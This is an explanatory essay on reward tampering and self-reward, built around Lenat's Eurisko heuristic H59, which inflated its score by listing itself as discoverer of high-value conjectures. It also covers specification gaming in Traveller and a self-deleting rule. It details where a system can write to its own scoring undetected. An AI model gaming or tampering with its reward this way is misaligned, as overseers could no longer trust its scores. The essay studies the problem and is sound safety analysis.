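# Reward tampering and self-reward: Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic and the problem of rewards a system can alter

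## Scores, credit and who can change them

Eurisko, a discovery program that Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University, used heuristics, which are rules of thumb that suggest what to try next. The program synthesized one called H59 and soon scored it at 999 out of 1000. Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that H59 reached that score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture.

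Many computer systems improve in roughly the way Eurisko did. Something scores what they do, and the parts that score well get more use while the rest gradually fall out of use. This works as long as better work is the easiest way to get a higher score. It can fail when the system has write access to its own scoring, meaning it can change the code or data its scores depend on. Even a very simple system can fail in this way, so the subject starts with ordinary questions about programs, such as what the system could write to and why the false entry raised the score.

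### Three rules and a list

Imagine a small program that looks for patterns in whole numbers. Rule A picks a type of number to study, Rule B works out examples, and Rule C turns the examples into a conjecture. Suppose Rule A picks the odd numbers. Rule B adds them up from the start and gets 1, then 1 + 3 = 4, then 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. Rule C proposes that the sum of the first *n* odd numbers is always *n* squared. Scoring code tests this on ninety values of *n* and gives one point for each success, for a total of 90.

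The scoring code is the program's evaluator. An evaluator is whatever turns behaviour or results into a score, and it can be a formula, a set of tests, a person or another model. A learning system's reward is the score it is trained or designed to raise, and the reward function is the rule that computes the reward from what the evaluator observes.

So far the 90 points belong to the conjecture. The program has to choose which rules to run more often, so it needs a way to pass the points back to the rules. This is called credit assignment, which means deciding which parts of a system deserve praise or blame for a result. It is hard in general. If Rule A had picked the even numbers, for example, Rules B and C would have found a different pattern, so it isn't obvious how much of the 90 is due to Rule A. The small program uses a simple method, writing the names of the contributing rules in a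 list beside the conjecture (the credit record) and splitting the points evenly, 30 to each. Each rule's running total then determines how often the program runs it and whether the program copies or deletes it.

Nothing in this setup checks whether the rules on the list actually helped. Suppose a fourth rule, D, does no work but contains a line of code that adds "D" to every list. The 90 points are now split four ways, 22.5 each. Over ten conjectures of the same value, Rule D collects 225 points, while a rule that helped with two of them collects 45. Rule D needs no plan or understanding to earn more points. A copying error could have added the line of code, and the program would then keep and copy Rule D, as it does any rule with a high total.

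The formula for assigning credit affects how visible this is. With an even split, Rule D's gain comes out of the other rules' shares, and somebody watching their totals might notice the drop. If the program instead gave the full 90 points to every name on the list, the other rules would lose no points, and the only sign would be Rule D's surprisingly high score.

### Gaming, tampering and self-grading

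Suppose Rule C starts proposing that every number equals itself. The conjecture passes all ninety tests and earns 90 points, but it is worthless. This is specification gaming, which means earning a high score through a flaw in what the designer asked for, without changing the evaluator. The designer can revise the scoring formula, for instance by deducting points from conjectures that follow directly from a definition. Rule C may then find another worthless conjecture that scores well, and the designer has to patch the formula again.

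Rule D's false entry is a different sort of fault, and so is a rule that changes the conjecture's score in memory from 90 to 900. Both are reward tampering, which means earning a high score by changing the evaluator's code, inputs or records. A better formula for judging conjectures would prevent neither. Rule D would still get its share under the best possible formula, because it takes credit from a good conjecture that deserves its points.

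Self-reward means that a system, or part of one, sets or claims its own credit. In the simplest case, a program has no scoring code and has each rule grade its own contribution from 0 to 100. A rule that always reports 100 will beat one that reports accurately, and it needs no unauthorized access to do so, because the designer gave it the job of grading. Self-reward can overlap with tampering, as when Rule D alters a record to claim credit for itself. But a rule that erased a rival's total would be tampering without self-reward, while the self-grading rule rewards itself just by filling in the record it was given.

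The boundary between gaming and tampering depends on where one thinks the evaluator ends. It seems better to draw it by what a record is meant to hold than by what the rules were permitted to change, since a designer may never have thought to forbid anything. The list in the small program is meant to hold the names of the rules that contributed, so a false name corrupts it even if nothing prevented Rule D from writing one. A self-assigned grade is meant to hold whatever the rule reports, so an inflated grade doesn't corrupt it. Someone could still argue that the evaluator in the small program is only the formula that credits every rule on the list, and that Rule D, which was free to write to the list, therefore gamed a bad formula.

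### Wireheading

Wireheading means driving the reward signal directly instead of doing what the reward is meant to encourage. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trace the term to experiments on rats with electrodes in their brains. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported that current in certain brain regions acts as a reward, meaning that the animal repeats whatever action produced it.

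Thompson's memoir *James Olds* (1999) reprints the psychologist's own account of his experiments with electrical stimulation of rats' brains. At first the experimenter controlled the current with a button, and by giving a small shock for each step in the right direction, he could steer a rat to almost any spot in its box. A rat that had gone without food for 24 hours learned to run to the point in a T-shaped maze where the current came on, and it stopped there every time without going on to the food. Then Olds gave the animal a lever that worked the current, and it stimulated its own brain about once every five seconds. When he switched the current off, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. Both arrangements used the same kind of electrical reward, but giving the rat control of it changed what the rat learned, from following a route to pressing a lever.

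Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, considered the human version of this problem in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He argued that if people could control their own pleasure systems, they could have the pleasure of success without achieving anything, and that would be "the end of everything". He thought that minds have some protection against this. Repetition becomes boring even when the activity was pleasant at first, and Minsky held that every learning machine must have some such scheme, or it could get stuck repeating one activity forever. The second protection amounts to restricted access, since people find it hard to see what happens in their own minds and even harder to alter the parts that set their ideals.

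Authors disagree on how wireheading relates to the other terms. Africa and Ting first contrast it with reward hacking. On their account, reward hacking exploits a reward function that correctly measures what it was built to measure but captures the real objective poorly, while wireheading interferes with the measurement itself. They then call wireheading a subset of reward hacking, which does not quite fit this contrast, because interference with the measurement cannot be a kind of reward hacking if reward hacking requires an intact measurement. The second usage is more convenient, with reward hacking as the umbrella term for both specification gaming and reward tampering. Wireheading overlaps heavily with tampering but also includes some self-grading, and Africa and Ting apply the word to a language model that gives itself top marks when those marks are its reward.

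They draw the distinction because the two problems need different solutions, which is true despite the confusion over names. A badly specified reward needs a better specification, while preventing interference with the measurement requires a system built so that the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot gain control of it.

Some cases are still hard to classify. One of the examples of reward hacking that Africa and Ting give is a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object, so that it appeared to have grasped the object. The gripper only moved, as it was supposed to, and altered neither the camera nor the code. But the image no longer carried information about the grasp, and corrupting an evaluator's input has the same effect. A second camera might have helped, but a stricter judge looking at the same image probably would not have. When choosing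 a repair, it matters more to know which part of the measurement failed than to decide which of the two names fits the gripper's behavior.

### Five places to write

In the small program, a rule that could write anywhere could gain credit by changing any of five places. Larger systems have the same places, though often under other names, and sometimes two of them are merged.

1. The scoring code. A rule that can edit this can make every later result score 90, and the change stays in force until somebody reads the code.
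2. The inputs to the scoring code, which here are the conjecture and the ninety test cases. If a rule swaps the cases that a conjecture fails for cases that it passes, the conjecture gets full marks from code that still runs exactly as the designer wrote it.
3. The stored scores. Once the scoring code has finished, the 90 sits in memory as an ordinary number, and turning it into 900 takes a single write.
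4. The credit record. The conjecture can be good and its score correct while the list of names beside it is false.
5. The rule that pays out credit. Replace "equal shares" with "everything to the last name on the list", and even a truthful list hands one rule the whole 90.

Changes are easier to catch in some places than in others. A person can catch an altered score by running a clean copy of the scoring code on the same conjecture, with the original test cases, and comparing the two scores. This check won't catch Rule D, because the conjecture deserved its 90 points and the two scores will match. Catching Rule D requires a separate log of which rules ran and what each one changed, stored where the rules can't write. Otherwise, a rule could edit the log too.

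A designer who protects only the scoring code, the part that looks most like "the evaluator", therefore leaves the other four places open to change. A rule can also make changes indirectly. If it has no permission to edit the list, it may still be able to call another part of the program that does, and get the name added that way. So the designer needs to check, for each of the five places, whether anything the rule can trigger will end up writing there.

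Write access also only partly explains why false credit spreads, because a false entry helps a rule only if something later reads the entry and acts on it. Suppose the small program printed its totals for a person to read and never used them to decide which rules to run, copy or delete. Rule D would still reach 225 points, but the points would bring it no extra runs or copies, and the line of code that adds its name would spread no faster than any other line.

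## How Eurisko recorded credit for its heuristics

Eurisko grew out of AM, an earlier program of Lenat's that looked for new concepts and conjectures in mathematics. AM stored the definition of each concept as a short program in the language Lisp and made new concepts by altering those programs. The definition of a set of sets, for example, checks that something is a set and that all its members are sets. AM could replace "set" with "list", treat the result as the definition of a more general concept, and look for examples. Lenat came to think that this had worked partly by luck, because Lisp suits mathematics so well that a small change to a useful definition often gives another useful definition.

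Lenat blamed AM's eventual failure on its inability to discover new heuristics for the fields it opened up. He conceived Eurisko in 1976 to solve this problem by treating heuristics as one more subject to explore and applying the existing heuristics to each other. The results were terrible at first, because each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, many of them over a page long, and a random change to a page of Lisp usually breaks it. Over about six years, Lenat split these parts into many small labelled pieces. As the average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3, the program's changes began to produce usable heuristics.

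By 1983 he had run Eurisko in eight areas, including number theory, chip design and the wargame Traveller, where its fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. Splitting the heuristics into small pieces made them much easier to improve. But some of those pieces held the code a heuristic used to record its own contribution, and the program could change that code as easily as any other.

### Units, slots and two kinds of Worth

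Eurisko kept each concept in a unit, a record made up of named fields called slots. The unit for a weapon in Traveller had slots for the categories the weapon belonged to and the damage it did. A heuristic was also a unit, with slots for its conditions, its actions and a description in English. Each kind of slot had its own unit too. A unit called Worth described the Worth slot and had a Worth of its own.

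Worth was the program's score for a unit, from 0 to 1000. By 1983 many units had a second such score, MyWorth. Lenat used the prefix "My" for facts about a unit as a piece of data inside Eurisko, rather than facts about the thing it represented. The Worth of the unit EnergyGun rated how useful energy guns were on a ship, while its MyWorth rated how useful the unit had been to the program. That depended on how compact the unit was, how little computing time it had wasted, how many interesting analogies had come from it and how many changes to it had been fruitful.

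Both scores for EnergyGun started at 500. Many simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armor to be safe from energy guns. Almost all ships then carried that much, so fleets with energy guns kept losing, and the Worth of EnergyGun gradually fell to 100. Eurisko lowered its MyWorth to 400 after spending some time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons and finding little. A decisive weapon could therefore have a low MyWorth if studying it produced nothing useful.

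The falling Worth also shows that blame is hard to assign even when nobody has tampered with the score. The score was accurate, but Eurisko blamed the wrong property for the energy guns' failure. Energy guns cannot hit anything at long range, and Eurisko derived from this the heuristic that a weapon useless at one range is probably not worth buying in quantity. Lenat thought this was good advice, but the guns had failed mainly because of the armor.

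It is less clear what two scores would measure for a heuristic, since a heuristic is useful only to the program. In a log of a 20 March run saved by Lenat (1981), the slots listed for the heuristics H2 and H5 include Worth but not MyWorth, so Eurisko apparently used a single number for both purposes at that stage.

Another slot, MyCreator, held the name of the unit's creator. For EnergyGun this was Lenat, who made it on 4 June 1981 by editing the unit for nuclear missiles. When the program made a unit itself, MyCreator held the name of the heuristic responsible, and the creation-time slot pointed to the task as well as the date. Lenat wanted heuristics to learn from these records, for instance by finding a pattern in everything that a new heuristic had tried to produce, so the records had to be ordinary data that heuristics could read.

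Eurisko also made it easy to write to a slot, using a function called PUT. Lenat describes only one extra piece of information worth supplying with the new value, an indication of how it was justified. For example, a value worked out in a hurry could be marked as doubtful. He mentions no check on whether the caller was allowed to change that slot.

### Choosing a topic, a task and a rule

Eurisko ran in three nested loops. It picked a topic, such as games or number theory, and worked on it for anywhere from minutes to, occasionally, days of computing time. Within the topic, it picked a task from an agenda, a list in which each task had a priority and a set of reasons. Before starting the top task, it checked whether the reasons still held. If the task's priority had dropped below that of the next one, Eurisko returned that task to the agenda. Once it had chosen a task, it gathered the heuristics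 that might help and ran them until they had all finished or the time ran out.

Worth was one of several factors that decided which heuristic ran first. Other things being equal, the program ran a rule earlier if it was more specific, faster or older, had a higher Worth, or asked the user fewer questions. A high Worth therefore did not guarantee that a rule would run, but it helped whenever the other factors were close.

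After each task, Eurisko reviewed how many rules had succeeded and how long the work had taken, and considered whether to try the task again. It reviewed single rules much less thoroughly, which Lenat thought was necessary. For each rule, it recorded only the time and memory used, the new units created and similar details. Lenat describes no step at this level that compared a rule's claims to credit with what the rule had done.

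Because heuristics were units, the same loops could work on them. Lenat gives the example of H12, a heuristic that the program had used many times. Another heuristic was to generalize any operator that had succeeded often, and heuristics counted as operators, so the program copied H12 and replaced AND with OR in the copy's preliminary test of relevance. The copy passed this test much more often than H12 did, but was truly relevant no more often. Eurisko deleted the copy and wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, such as one against ever replacing AND with OR in a condition. It gave each of these only some chance of being followed and kept detailed records of their performance. One of them eventually became permanent, along with a variant of another.

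Lenat had also stored the loops as units so that Eurisko could improve its own control code. He reports that its attempts always produced bugs.

### Credit tags in the run logs

The log of 20 March shows how Eurisko kept track of credit while it worked. The log comes from an early version of the program, whose original rules were numbered only up to H12, and H59 does not appear in it.

The second task in the log is to find examples of perfect squares. Its entry gives a priority of 825, the unit and slot to fill, a reason for doing so, and the tag (CreditTo H7), which credits H7 for proposing the task. H7 is the heuristic that suggests looking for examples when a concept has none. The program first needed some results of squaring numbers, so H10 proposed a task to collect them, and that task has the tag (CreditTo H10). After collecting 200 squarings, the program returned to the original task,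 which still had H7's tag, and recorded 200 perfect squares.

A tag can also hold several names. The heuristic H1 looks for operations whose results are occasionally very good but mostly poor, and suggests making more specialized versions of them. To pass its test, at least one result, but fewer than a fifth of them, must have a high Worth. At Task 17 the program applied H1 to itself, and the test succeeded. The resulting task, to find specializations of H1, has the tag (CreditTo H1). H5 then picked some of H1's slots at random and proposed a separate task to change each one. These tasks have the tag (CreditTo H5 H1).

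The log also prints much of H5's code, which shows how the second name got there. H5's instructions are to read the list of names on the current task, add "H5" to the front, and attach the longer list to each new task. H5 therefore added its own name to the record just as Rule D did in the small program, except that H5 had done some of the work. Eurisko had no separate log of contributions to confirm this.

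Credit could also count against a rule. After Task 118 Lenat interrupted the run and opened H2 in an editor, so much of its code is in the log. H2 acts when a task has just produced new units:

1. It looks up the Creditors of each new unit, meaning the rules named as having helped to create it.
2. From these it selects rules that have run at least a certain number of times and whose results have never been put to any use. It considers only rules on a list called NewU, which seems to hold units that the program made itself.
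3. If such a rule has a Worth of 175 or less, H2 deletes it. Before doing so, it runs a set of "hindsight" rules on the condemned unit.

The short description of H2 is "Kill a concept that leads to lots of garbage". The program could therefore delete a rule because its name was on a new unit, and if that name was false, the program could scrutinize the wrong rule.

How credit turned into Worth is less clear. H1's Worth rose from 705 at Task 143 to 707 at Task 151 and 713 by Task 200, while the program created many new units from tasks that named H1. The credit may have raised the score, but the log doesn't show the calculation, and Lenat's 1983 paper gives no formula for it. Researchers could look for the calculation in Lenat's source code, which has resurfaced and runs again.

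### Mutations in the names and the scores

H1's own name appears three times in the code for its actions, once as the credit tag and twice in formulas that use H1's Worth.

When H1 proposes specializing some operation *f*, it sets the priority of the task to the average of two Worths, its own and that of *f*. It also creates a conjecture, a unit stating that specializations of *f* may be valuable, and gives it a Worth according to this formula:

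Worth of the conjecture = average of (a) how close the share of good results is to one tenth and (b) the average Worth of H1 and *f*

If these are ordinary averages, raising H1's Worth by 100 points raises the priority of its tasks by 50 and the Worth of its conjectures by 25. A rule with a high score therefore got more attention for its proposals before anyone knew whether they were any good.

Eurisko could change all three mentions of the name. To specialize a piece of code, it often replaced the name of a unit in that code with the name of a more specialized unit. This makes sense for a concept, as when the program replaced "Applics", the applications of an operation, with "DirectApplics" in one copy of H1. But H1 was also the name of a unit, and the copies H1-1, H1-2 and so on were its specializations. The program treated a rule's signature like any other word in the code.

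In these logs, the line that describes a change often disagrees with the new code printed below it. At Task 21 of the 20 March run, the line reads "H1 -> H1-1", but both mentions of H1 are unchanged in the new code. The program had instead replaced "Specializations" with "SubSlots". A log that Lenat (1981) saved on 24 March has the same code under the same misleading line. A log from 29 March (Lenat, 1981) also has this code, but under a line that describes the change correctly.

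| Run and task | Change according to the log's description | Change in the printed code |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March, Task 21 | H1 to H1-1 | "Specializations" became "SubSlots"; the credit tag still names H1 |
| 20 March, Task 23 | H1 to H1-2 | The formula for a conjecture's Worth uses H1-2 |
| 20 March, Task 153 | H1 to H1-4 | The credit tag names H1-2 |
| 20 March, Task 380 | H5 to H5-5 | The formula for a task's priority uses H5-4; the credit list still gets H5 |
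| 24 March, Task 20 | H1 to H1-1 | "Specializations" became "SubSlots"; the credit tag still names H1 |
| 24 March, Task 22 | H1 to H1-2 | The formula for a conjecture's Worth uses H1-2 |
| 29 March, Task 18 | "Specializations" to "SubSlots" | As described; the credit tag still names H1 |
| 29 March, Task 19 | H1 to H1-1 | The formula for a conjecture's Worth uses H1-1 |

Of these changes, only the one at Task 153 put a different name in a credit tag, but an unchanged tag could also send credit to the wrong rule. Most copies of H1 tagged their tasks with their own names, such as H1-4 and H1-5, so the program evidently updated the name when it copied a rule. It seems not to have done this in the slot it was rewriting. The code of H1-2, the copy made at Task 21, still contained the tag for H1, so when H1-2 later proposed a task, the credit went to H1.

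Task 153 produced a copy called H1-11, whose code gave credit to H1-2 and still used H1's Worth to set priorities. Both details seem to show up at Task 357, a proposal to specialize H5. The entry doesn't name the rule that proposed it, but the conjectures' numbers follow the same sequence as the copies' numbers, which suggests it was H1-11. The proposal's tag reads (CreditTo H1-2). Its priority is 709, the average of H5's Worth of 706 and H1's 713, rounded down, while the matching proposals from the neighboring copies H1-12 and H1-13 got 707. At Task 382 the program followed up the proposal by creating a new unit, with H1-2 still on the credit list.

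The log contains no evidence that H1-2 benefited from this. The two extra points of priority were trivial, and the false name came from a random substitution, much like the copying error that could have produced Rule D.

The program also changed stored scores directly. At Task 38 it copied the unit Abbrev and changed the copy's Worth from 300 to 26, leaving the original at 300. At the next task it made another copy with a Worth of 283. Neither copy had yet done anything to earn a different score, but the scores immediately affected the program's priorities. The task of finding examples for the copy at 283 got a priority of 492, while the same task for the copy at 26 got 363.

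All nineteen changes of this kind in the 20 March log lowered the Worth, probably because the program specialized numbers by reducing them. It also reduced other numbers in the code, such as a 13 that became a 9. A copy could therefore lose Worth at random this way but apparently could not gain any. This limit came from the choice of operator, not from any protection of the score, which was an ordinary slot.

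By 29 March Eurisko had a check that caught some of these copies. The program marked a new unit for destruction if its criterial slots, the ones that define what a unit is, matched those of an existing unit. For example, it flagged a copy of the unit Worth that differed only in its score, 71 instead of 305. The check did not protect the credit record, because the slot containing H1's credit tag was criterial. A copy with a false name in its tag would have counted as a new rule.

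### Lenat's morning review

Lenat describes how he supplemented the program's scoring with his own evaluation during the Traveller runs, which took 1,300 hours of computing time. He let Eurisko run overnight on one or more machines and reviewed the results each morning, or after about 12 hours of machine time. He removed heuristics that he thought were invalid or undesirable and rewarded the ones he understood and liked. He also caught errors in new design rules that Eurisko would eventually have corrected, but only after wasting a lot of time.

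This makes it difficult to say how well the internal credit system worked by itself. A heuristic that survived for a week had passed Lenat's inspection several times, and its score could include rewards from him. Lenat openly credited himself with about 60 percent of the first tournament win and Eurisko with 40 percent, and added that neither could have won alone. He didn't say how he arrived at those figures, and a much better estimate would be hard to make because every surviving rule reflected both his choices and the program's.

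As a human reviewer, Lenat had an advantage over the credit record because he could read a rule and ask whether it made sense, whatever its score. But he had to understand the rule first, and the program could produce a lot between reviews. In the 20 March run, H1 had 42 numbered copies by Task 218. When the program reached H5 at Task 340, one copy after another proposed specializing H5 for practically the same reason. The run ended with 127 new units, 389 tasks still waiting and almost no free memory.

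## The heuristic that listed itself as a discoverer

H59 was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko synthesized, and it quickly reached its Worth of 999. Valuable new heuristics were rare (about 500 hours of work on mathematics produced only 11), so Lenat was excited to find one with an almost perfect score. He examined it but could not understand why it scored so well. After monitoring it closely, he saw that it was adding its own name to the discoverers of every new conjecture with a high Worth.

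Lenat had to watch H59 run to see what it was doing, even though the pieces of a heuristic were by then only a few lines long. He does not print its code, but judging by the logs from March 1981, the problem may have been hard to spot by reading. Legitimate rules such as H5 also listed themselves as discoverers, so a line that did the same in H59 would have looked like ordinary bookkeeping. H59 apparently differed only in doing no useful work to earn the credit, and missing work is easy to overlook when reading code.

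H59's high score also drew Lenat's attention to it. A rule that used the same trick but stopped at a score of 750 would have looked like any other good rule, and Lenat would have had less reason to monitor it. He describes only one such rule, but the program may well have produced others. He calls the trick a "generic type of finessing" of the evaluation mechanism and found it particularly hard to prevent, so he eventually made some of the code impossible for the program to modify.

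### Credit without blame

Being on a credit list could hurt a rule as well as help it, because H2 used the names on those lists to find rules to delete. A legitimately credited rule is listed on what it helps to make before the result's value is known, so its name also appears on failures. H59 added its name only to conjectures with a high Worth, so H2 would have had no bad conjecture to trace back to it.

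A small calculation shows how much this matters. Lenat's own formula is unpublished, so the one below is only an illustration. Suppose that each time a rule signs a conjecture of worth *c*, the rule's own Worth, *W*, moves a fifth of the way towards *c*:

new *W* = *W* + 0.2 × (*c* − *W*)

A rule that starts with a Worth of 500 and signs only conjectures worth 999 gains 0.2 × 499, or about 100 points, from its first signature. Each further signature closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 999, so after *n* signatures the rule's Worth is 999 − 499 × 0.8ⁿ. An honest rule also starts at 500, but its conjectures average 450. For simplicity, the table treats each one as worth exactly 450.

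| Conjectures signed | Worth of a rule that signs only conjectures worth 999 | Worth of an honest rule whose conjectures are worth 450 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 600 | 490 |
| 5 | 835 | 466 |
| 10 | 945 | 455 |
| 20 | 993 | 451 |
| 31 | 999 | 450 |

The two rules could be dealing with the same conjectures. If one conjecture in five is worth 999 and the other four are worth 313, the average is about 450. The Worth of a rule that helped with all five will stay near 450, while the Worth of a rule that helped with none and added its name only to the best will rise towards 999. Rule D in the small program added its name to every list, so under this formula it would do no better than the honest rule. H59's success therefore depended as much on its test for high Worth as on falsely adding its name.

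A formula of this kind cannot raise a rule's Worth above that of the conjectures that list the rule as a discoverer. H59 could only have reached 999 this way if those conjectures were worth about 999, which seems doubtful. In H1's formula for the Worth of a conjecture, two Worths of about 705 in one half and a perfect 1000 in the other would have given only about 850.

Eurisko may instead have added points for each success. Suppose a good conjecture added 10 points to every rule that signed it and a poor one took 10 away. H59 would have gone from 500 to the top of the scale in about 50 signatures, and a rule with equal numbers of successes and failures would have stayed at 500. A rule would benefit from signing only good conjectures under either scheme, but H1's Worth rose by only a few points at a time during the March run, which looks more like the second.

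A high Worth could also have helped H59 to multiply. H1, whose own Worth was 713, would have given a proposal to specialize H59 a priority of 856, the average of their Worths. A proposal to specialize H5 would have had a priority of 709. The program would then have worked on variants of H59 before variants of useful rules. Lenat mentions no copies, perhaps because he caught the rule early.

Like Rule D, H59 needed neither a plan nor a wish for a high score. Lenat does not explain which changes produced H59, but the likely ingredients are all in the saved 20 March log (Lenat, 1981). H5 had code for signing, and H1 had a test that picked out results with a high Worth. At Task 19 the program made a new version of H1 by deleting words from one of its slots. That deletion was harmless because the slot held only a short description, but a rule that lost its working parts and kept such a test and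 the code for signing would have behaved much like H59.

### The heuristic that condemned itself

Lenat next describes a bug he found even stranger than H59. In what he calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko produced a heuristic under which all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to pick it as one of the first to delete, which solved the problem.

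The two rules had opposite effects on their own survival. H59 raised its own score, so the program kept it until a person stepped in. The second rule included itself among the rules to be deleted, so it would eventually delete itself without human intervention. How many other heuristics it deleted first depended on chance. If a program has 21 machine-made heuristics and such a rule deletes them in random order, it will delete an average of ten others before itself.

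The second rule also needed some way to tell which heuristics were machine-made, and the natural place to look was the MyCreator slot. If it checked that slot, it would have spared a machine-made heuristic that named Lenat as its creator. Lenat does not report that this happened, but a false name could in principle protect a heuristic as well as promote it.

Eurisko's developers knew by April 1980 that a rule could act against itself. *EURISKO and RLL paragraphs for NLM cannibalization* (1980), a project text from that month, gives the example of a heuristic that destroys any unit that requires too many runtime statistics, and adds that the rule might eventually apply to itself. H59 followed from the same design decision, which was to make heuristics data that other heuristics can act on. A rule can then damage or improve its own record, and the rules that improve their own records are the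 ones that last.

### Loopholes in the Traveller fleet game

Eurisko's fleets in the wargame Traveller also did well by exploiting flaws, but in a different way. Under the game's rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the largest power of ten below its current size, so a crew of 370 fell to 100 and a crew of 82 fell to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 on board, so the ship could fight on as before.

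The program found another loophole by accident. In one simulated battle, the only survivor of a losing fleet was a lifeboat so small and agile that the enemy could not hit it, round after round. Lenat therefore included one such ship in his 1981 fleet. The rules that year allowed repairs, so a losing player could leave that ship at the front, withdraw and repair all the others, and effectively start the battle again. Lenat pointed this out to his opponent in the final, who did a few calculations and surrendered without fighting.

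Most of the fleet was less exotic, though it still looked strange to experienced players. Almost all the other entrants had about 20 ships, each with one huge gun. Eurisko had 96, most of them slow and heavily armored, with dozens of small weapons each. Most of these ships carried a single laser, which was nearly useless as a weapon and served only to absorb damage, because the rules distributed hits somewhat unrealistically. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost 5. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the enemy had one.

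This was specification gaming, since the fleets won under the rules as written and nobody had altered them. The organizers responded by banning repairs for 1982 and making other changes that left many of the program's best designs illegal or useless. Eurisko then found new loopholes and won again, with a fleet made up mostly of fast ships with no armor. The journalist George Johnson interviewed Lenat for the Alicia Patterson Foundation. According to his article, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), the organizers held back the final 1982 rules until about a week before the tournament, and afterwards threatened to discontinue the event if Lenat entered and won a third time.

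This kind of revision would not have stopped H59, just as a better scoring formula would not have stopped Rule D. A stricter test of conjectures would only have changed which ones H59 added its name to.

Whether the loopholes were a fault depends on whose goal we consider. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, and he did not mind that most of the discoveries had little to do with real naval design. The game's designers had presumably hoped for more realistic fleets. H59 involves no such disagreement, because a false list of discoverers was no use to anyone.

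The tournament also tested Eurisko's fleet outside the program. Eurisko ran its practice battles internally, using rules stored in units that heuristics could edit. In principle, a heuristic could have changed those rules so that a weak fleet won every time. Lenat reports no such change, and a fleet that won only because of altered rules would have lost to human opponents in July. H59's score had no outside test because it depended only on records inside Eurisko, so it could stay at 999 until someone looked into it.

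### How the story changed

Lenat describes H59 in a single paragraph of his 1983 paper. He writes "we" but doesn't name anyone else who saw the rule, and he doesn't say when it arose or what the program was working on at the time.

The rule's number, H59, may be a clue to when it appeared. The original heuristics in the 20 March log went up only to H12. Lenat later added H61, H62 and H63 by hand for Traveller, and the unit for energy guns in that game dates from 4 June 1981. If he numbered heuristics in order and added the Traveller ones at about the same time as the energy guns, H59 appeared in the spring of 1981, but this is only a guess. In the March logs, the program gave the heuristics it made names such as H1-4, so a machine-made rule with a plain number must have got its name in some other way.

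In Johnson's 1984 retelling, the rule searched the new concepts for those with the highest Worth and inserted its name in their MyCreator slots. This could be a looser description of the same behavior, since conjectures were units in Eurisko, as other concepts were. But the slot matters because Lenat's phrase "one of the discoverers" implies a list, to which H59 could add its name without removing anyone else's. MyCreator was meant for one name, so adding a second would falsify the record, and replacing the first would take credit away from the real creator.

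Johnson also states that the rule did nothing useful, which Lenat only implies. Johnson may have learned this from Lenat in the interview or inferred it from the paper. He ends his article by calling H59 a heuristic that had "in effect" learned how to cheat. The words "in effect" matter because neither account suggests that H59 itself learned anything. The program produced the rule and then rewarded it for what it did.

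The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, compares some of Eurisko's heuristics to viruses. Its example is a rule that named itself as the creator of other useful heuristics, which caused the program to use it more often. In Lenat's account, the rule took credit for conjectures rather than heuristics, and he does not place the story in the Traveller runs, as the wiki does. The wiki's claim that the rule was used more often is reasonable, since a rule with a high Worth tended to run earlier. The comparison to viruses fits less well, because a virus spreads by getting a host to copy it, and Lenat describes a rule that put its name on other rules' discoveries but doesn't mention copying.

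The story of the self-deleting heuristic has also become neater. In a 1984 passage that Ralph Kenyon reproduces on his website, Eurisko finds that human rules tend to be better than its own, adds a rule to delete every machine-made rule, and deletes that rule first. Lenat wrote that this rule was one of the first deleted, so the program may already have deleted others.

These small differences can mislead anyone who uses the case to think about safeguards. For example, removing H59's ability to copy itself would have been pointless if the problem was a credit list that any rule could write to. Lenat's account is the safest to rely on, since he saw the program run and published soon afterwards.

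### How far to trust Lenat

Lenat's reliability is still in question. In *AM: A case study in AI methodology*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) raised doubts about his account of AM, Eurisko's predecessor. Lenat had described AM as a simple loop that repeatedly picked the top task and tried to carry it out, guided by separate heuristic rules. Ritchie and Hanna pointed out that some of those rules were part of the control code. Others, as published, relied on phrases such as "structurally similar" that Lenat never defined. One rule raised the priority of anything the user had mentioned recently, which let the user steer the program. They concluded that much of the discovery might have taken place in procedures that nobody had explained.

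Lenat and John Seely Brown replied in the same issue, in *Why AM and Eurisko appear to work* (1984). They conceded that any program that generates enough short pieces of Lisp will produce some that an observer can interpret as sophisticated mathematical concepts. They argued that this was interesting in itself, and that researchers should look for other languages in which short random expressions are often useful. *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko*, a blog post, attributes part of the dispute to the informal pseudocode in Lenat's thesis, which led critics to misunderstand the program.

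The criticism is serious, but it applies less to H59 than to the claims about mathematical discovery. To say that AM discovered prime numbers, someone has to interpret a piece of Lisp. The account of H59 requires much less interpretation, because Lenat could read its Worth of 999 from a slot and see it add its name to lists as it ran. The weakest part of the account is the claim that adding its name raised its Worth, because the formula is missing.

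Some of H59's 999 may also have come from Lenat, who rewarded heuristics by hand during the Traveller runs. This seems unlikely, because he describes rewarding rules that he understood and liked, and he didn't understand H59 until after it had reached its high score.

His motives are harder to judge. The story reflects badly on a program that was supposed to recognize good heuristics, so he is less likely to have invented it. But it's also a good anecdote, and it makes the program seem cleverer than a dull bug would. The March logs are better evidence for the story because they show rules that wrote their own names into credit lists and a program that altered those rules.

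The evidence for the tournament wins is firmer than the evidence for H59, which had no comparable outside witness. Many people saw the wins, and a Traveller magazine published the 1981 results with a full listing of the winning fleet.

### The program returns without the rule

For about forty years, hardly anybody could check Lenat's reports on Eurisko against the program. He had invited readers of his thesis to take a copy of AM and told them which files they needed, but he was much more protective of Eurisko. When people asked him for the programs in later decades, he said he had not kept copies.

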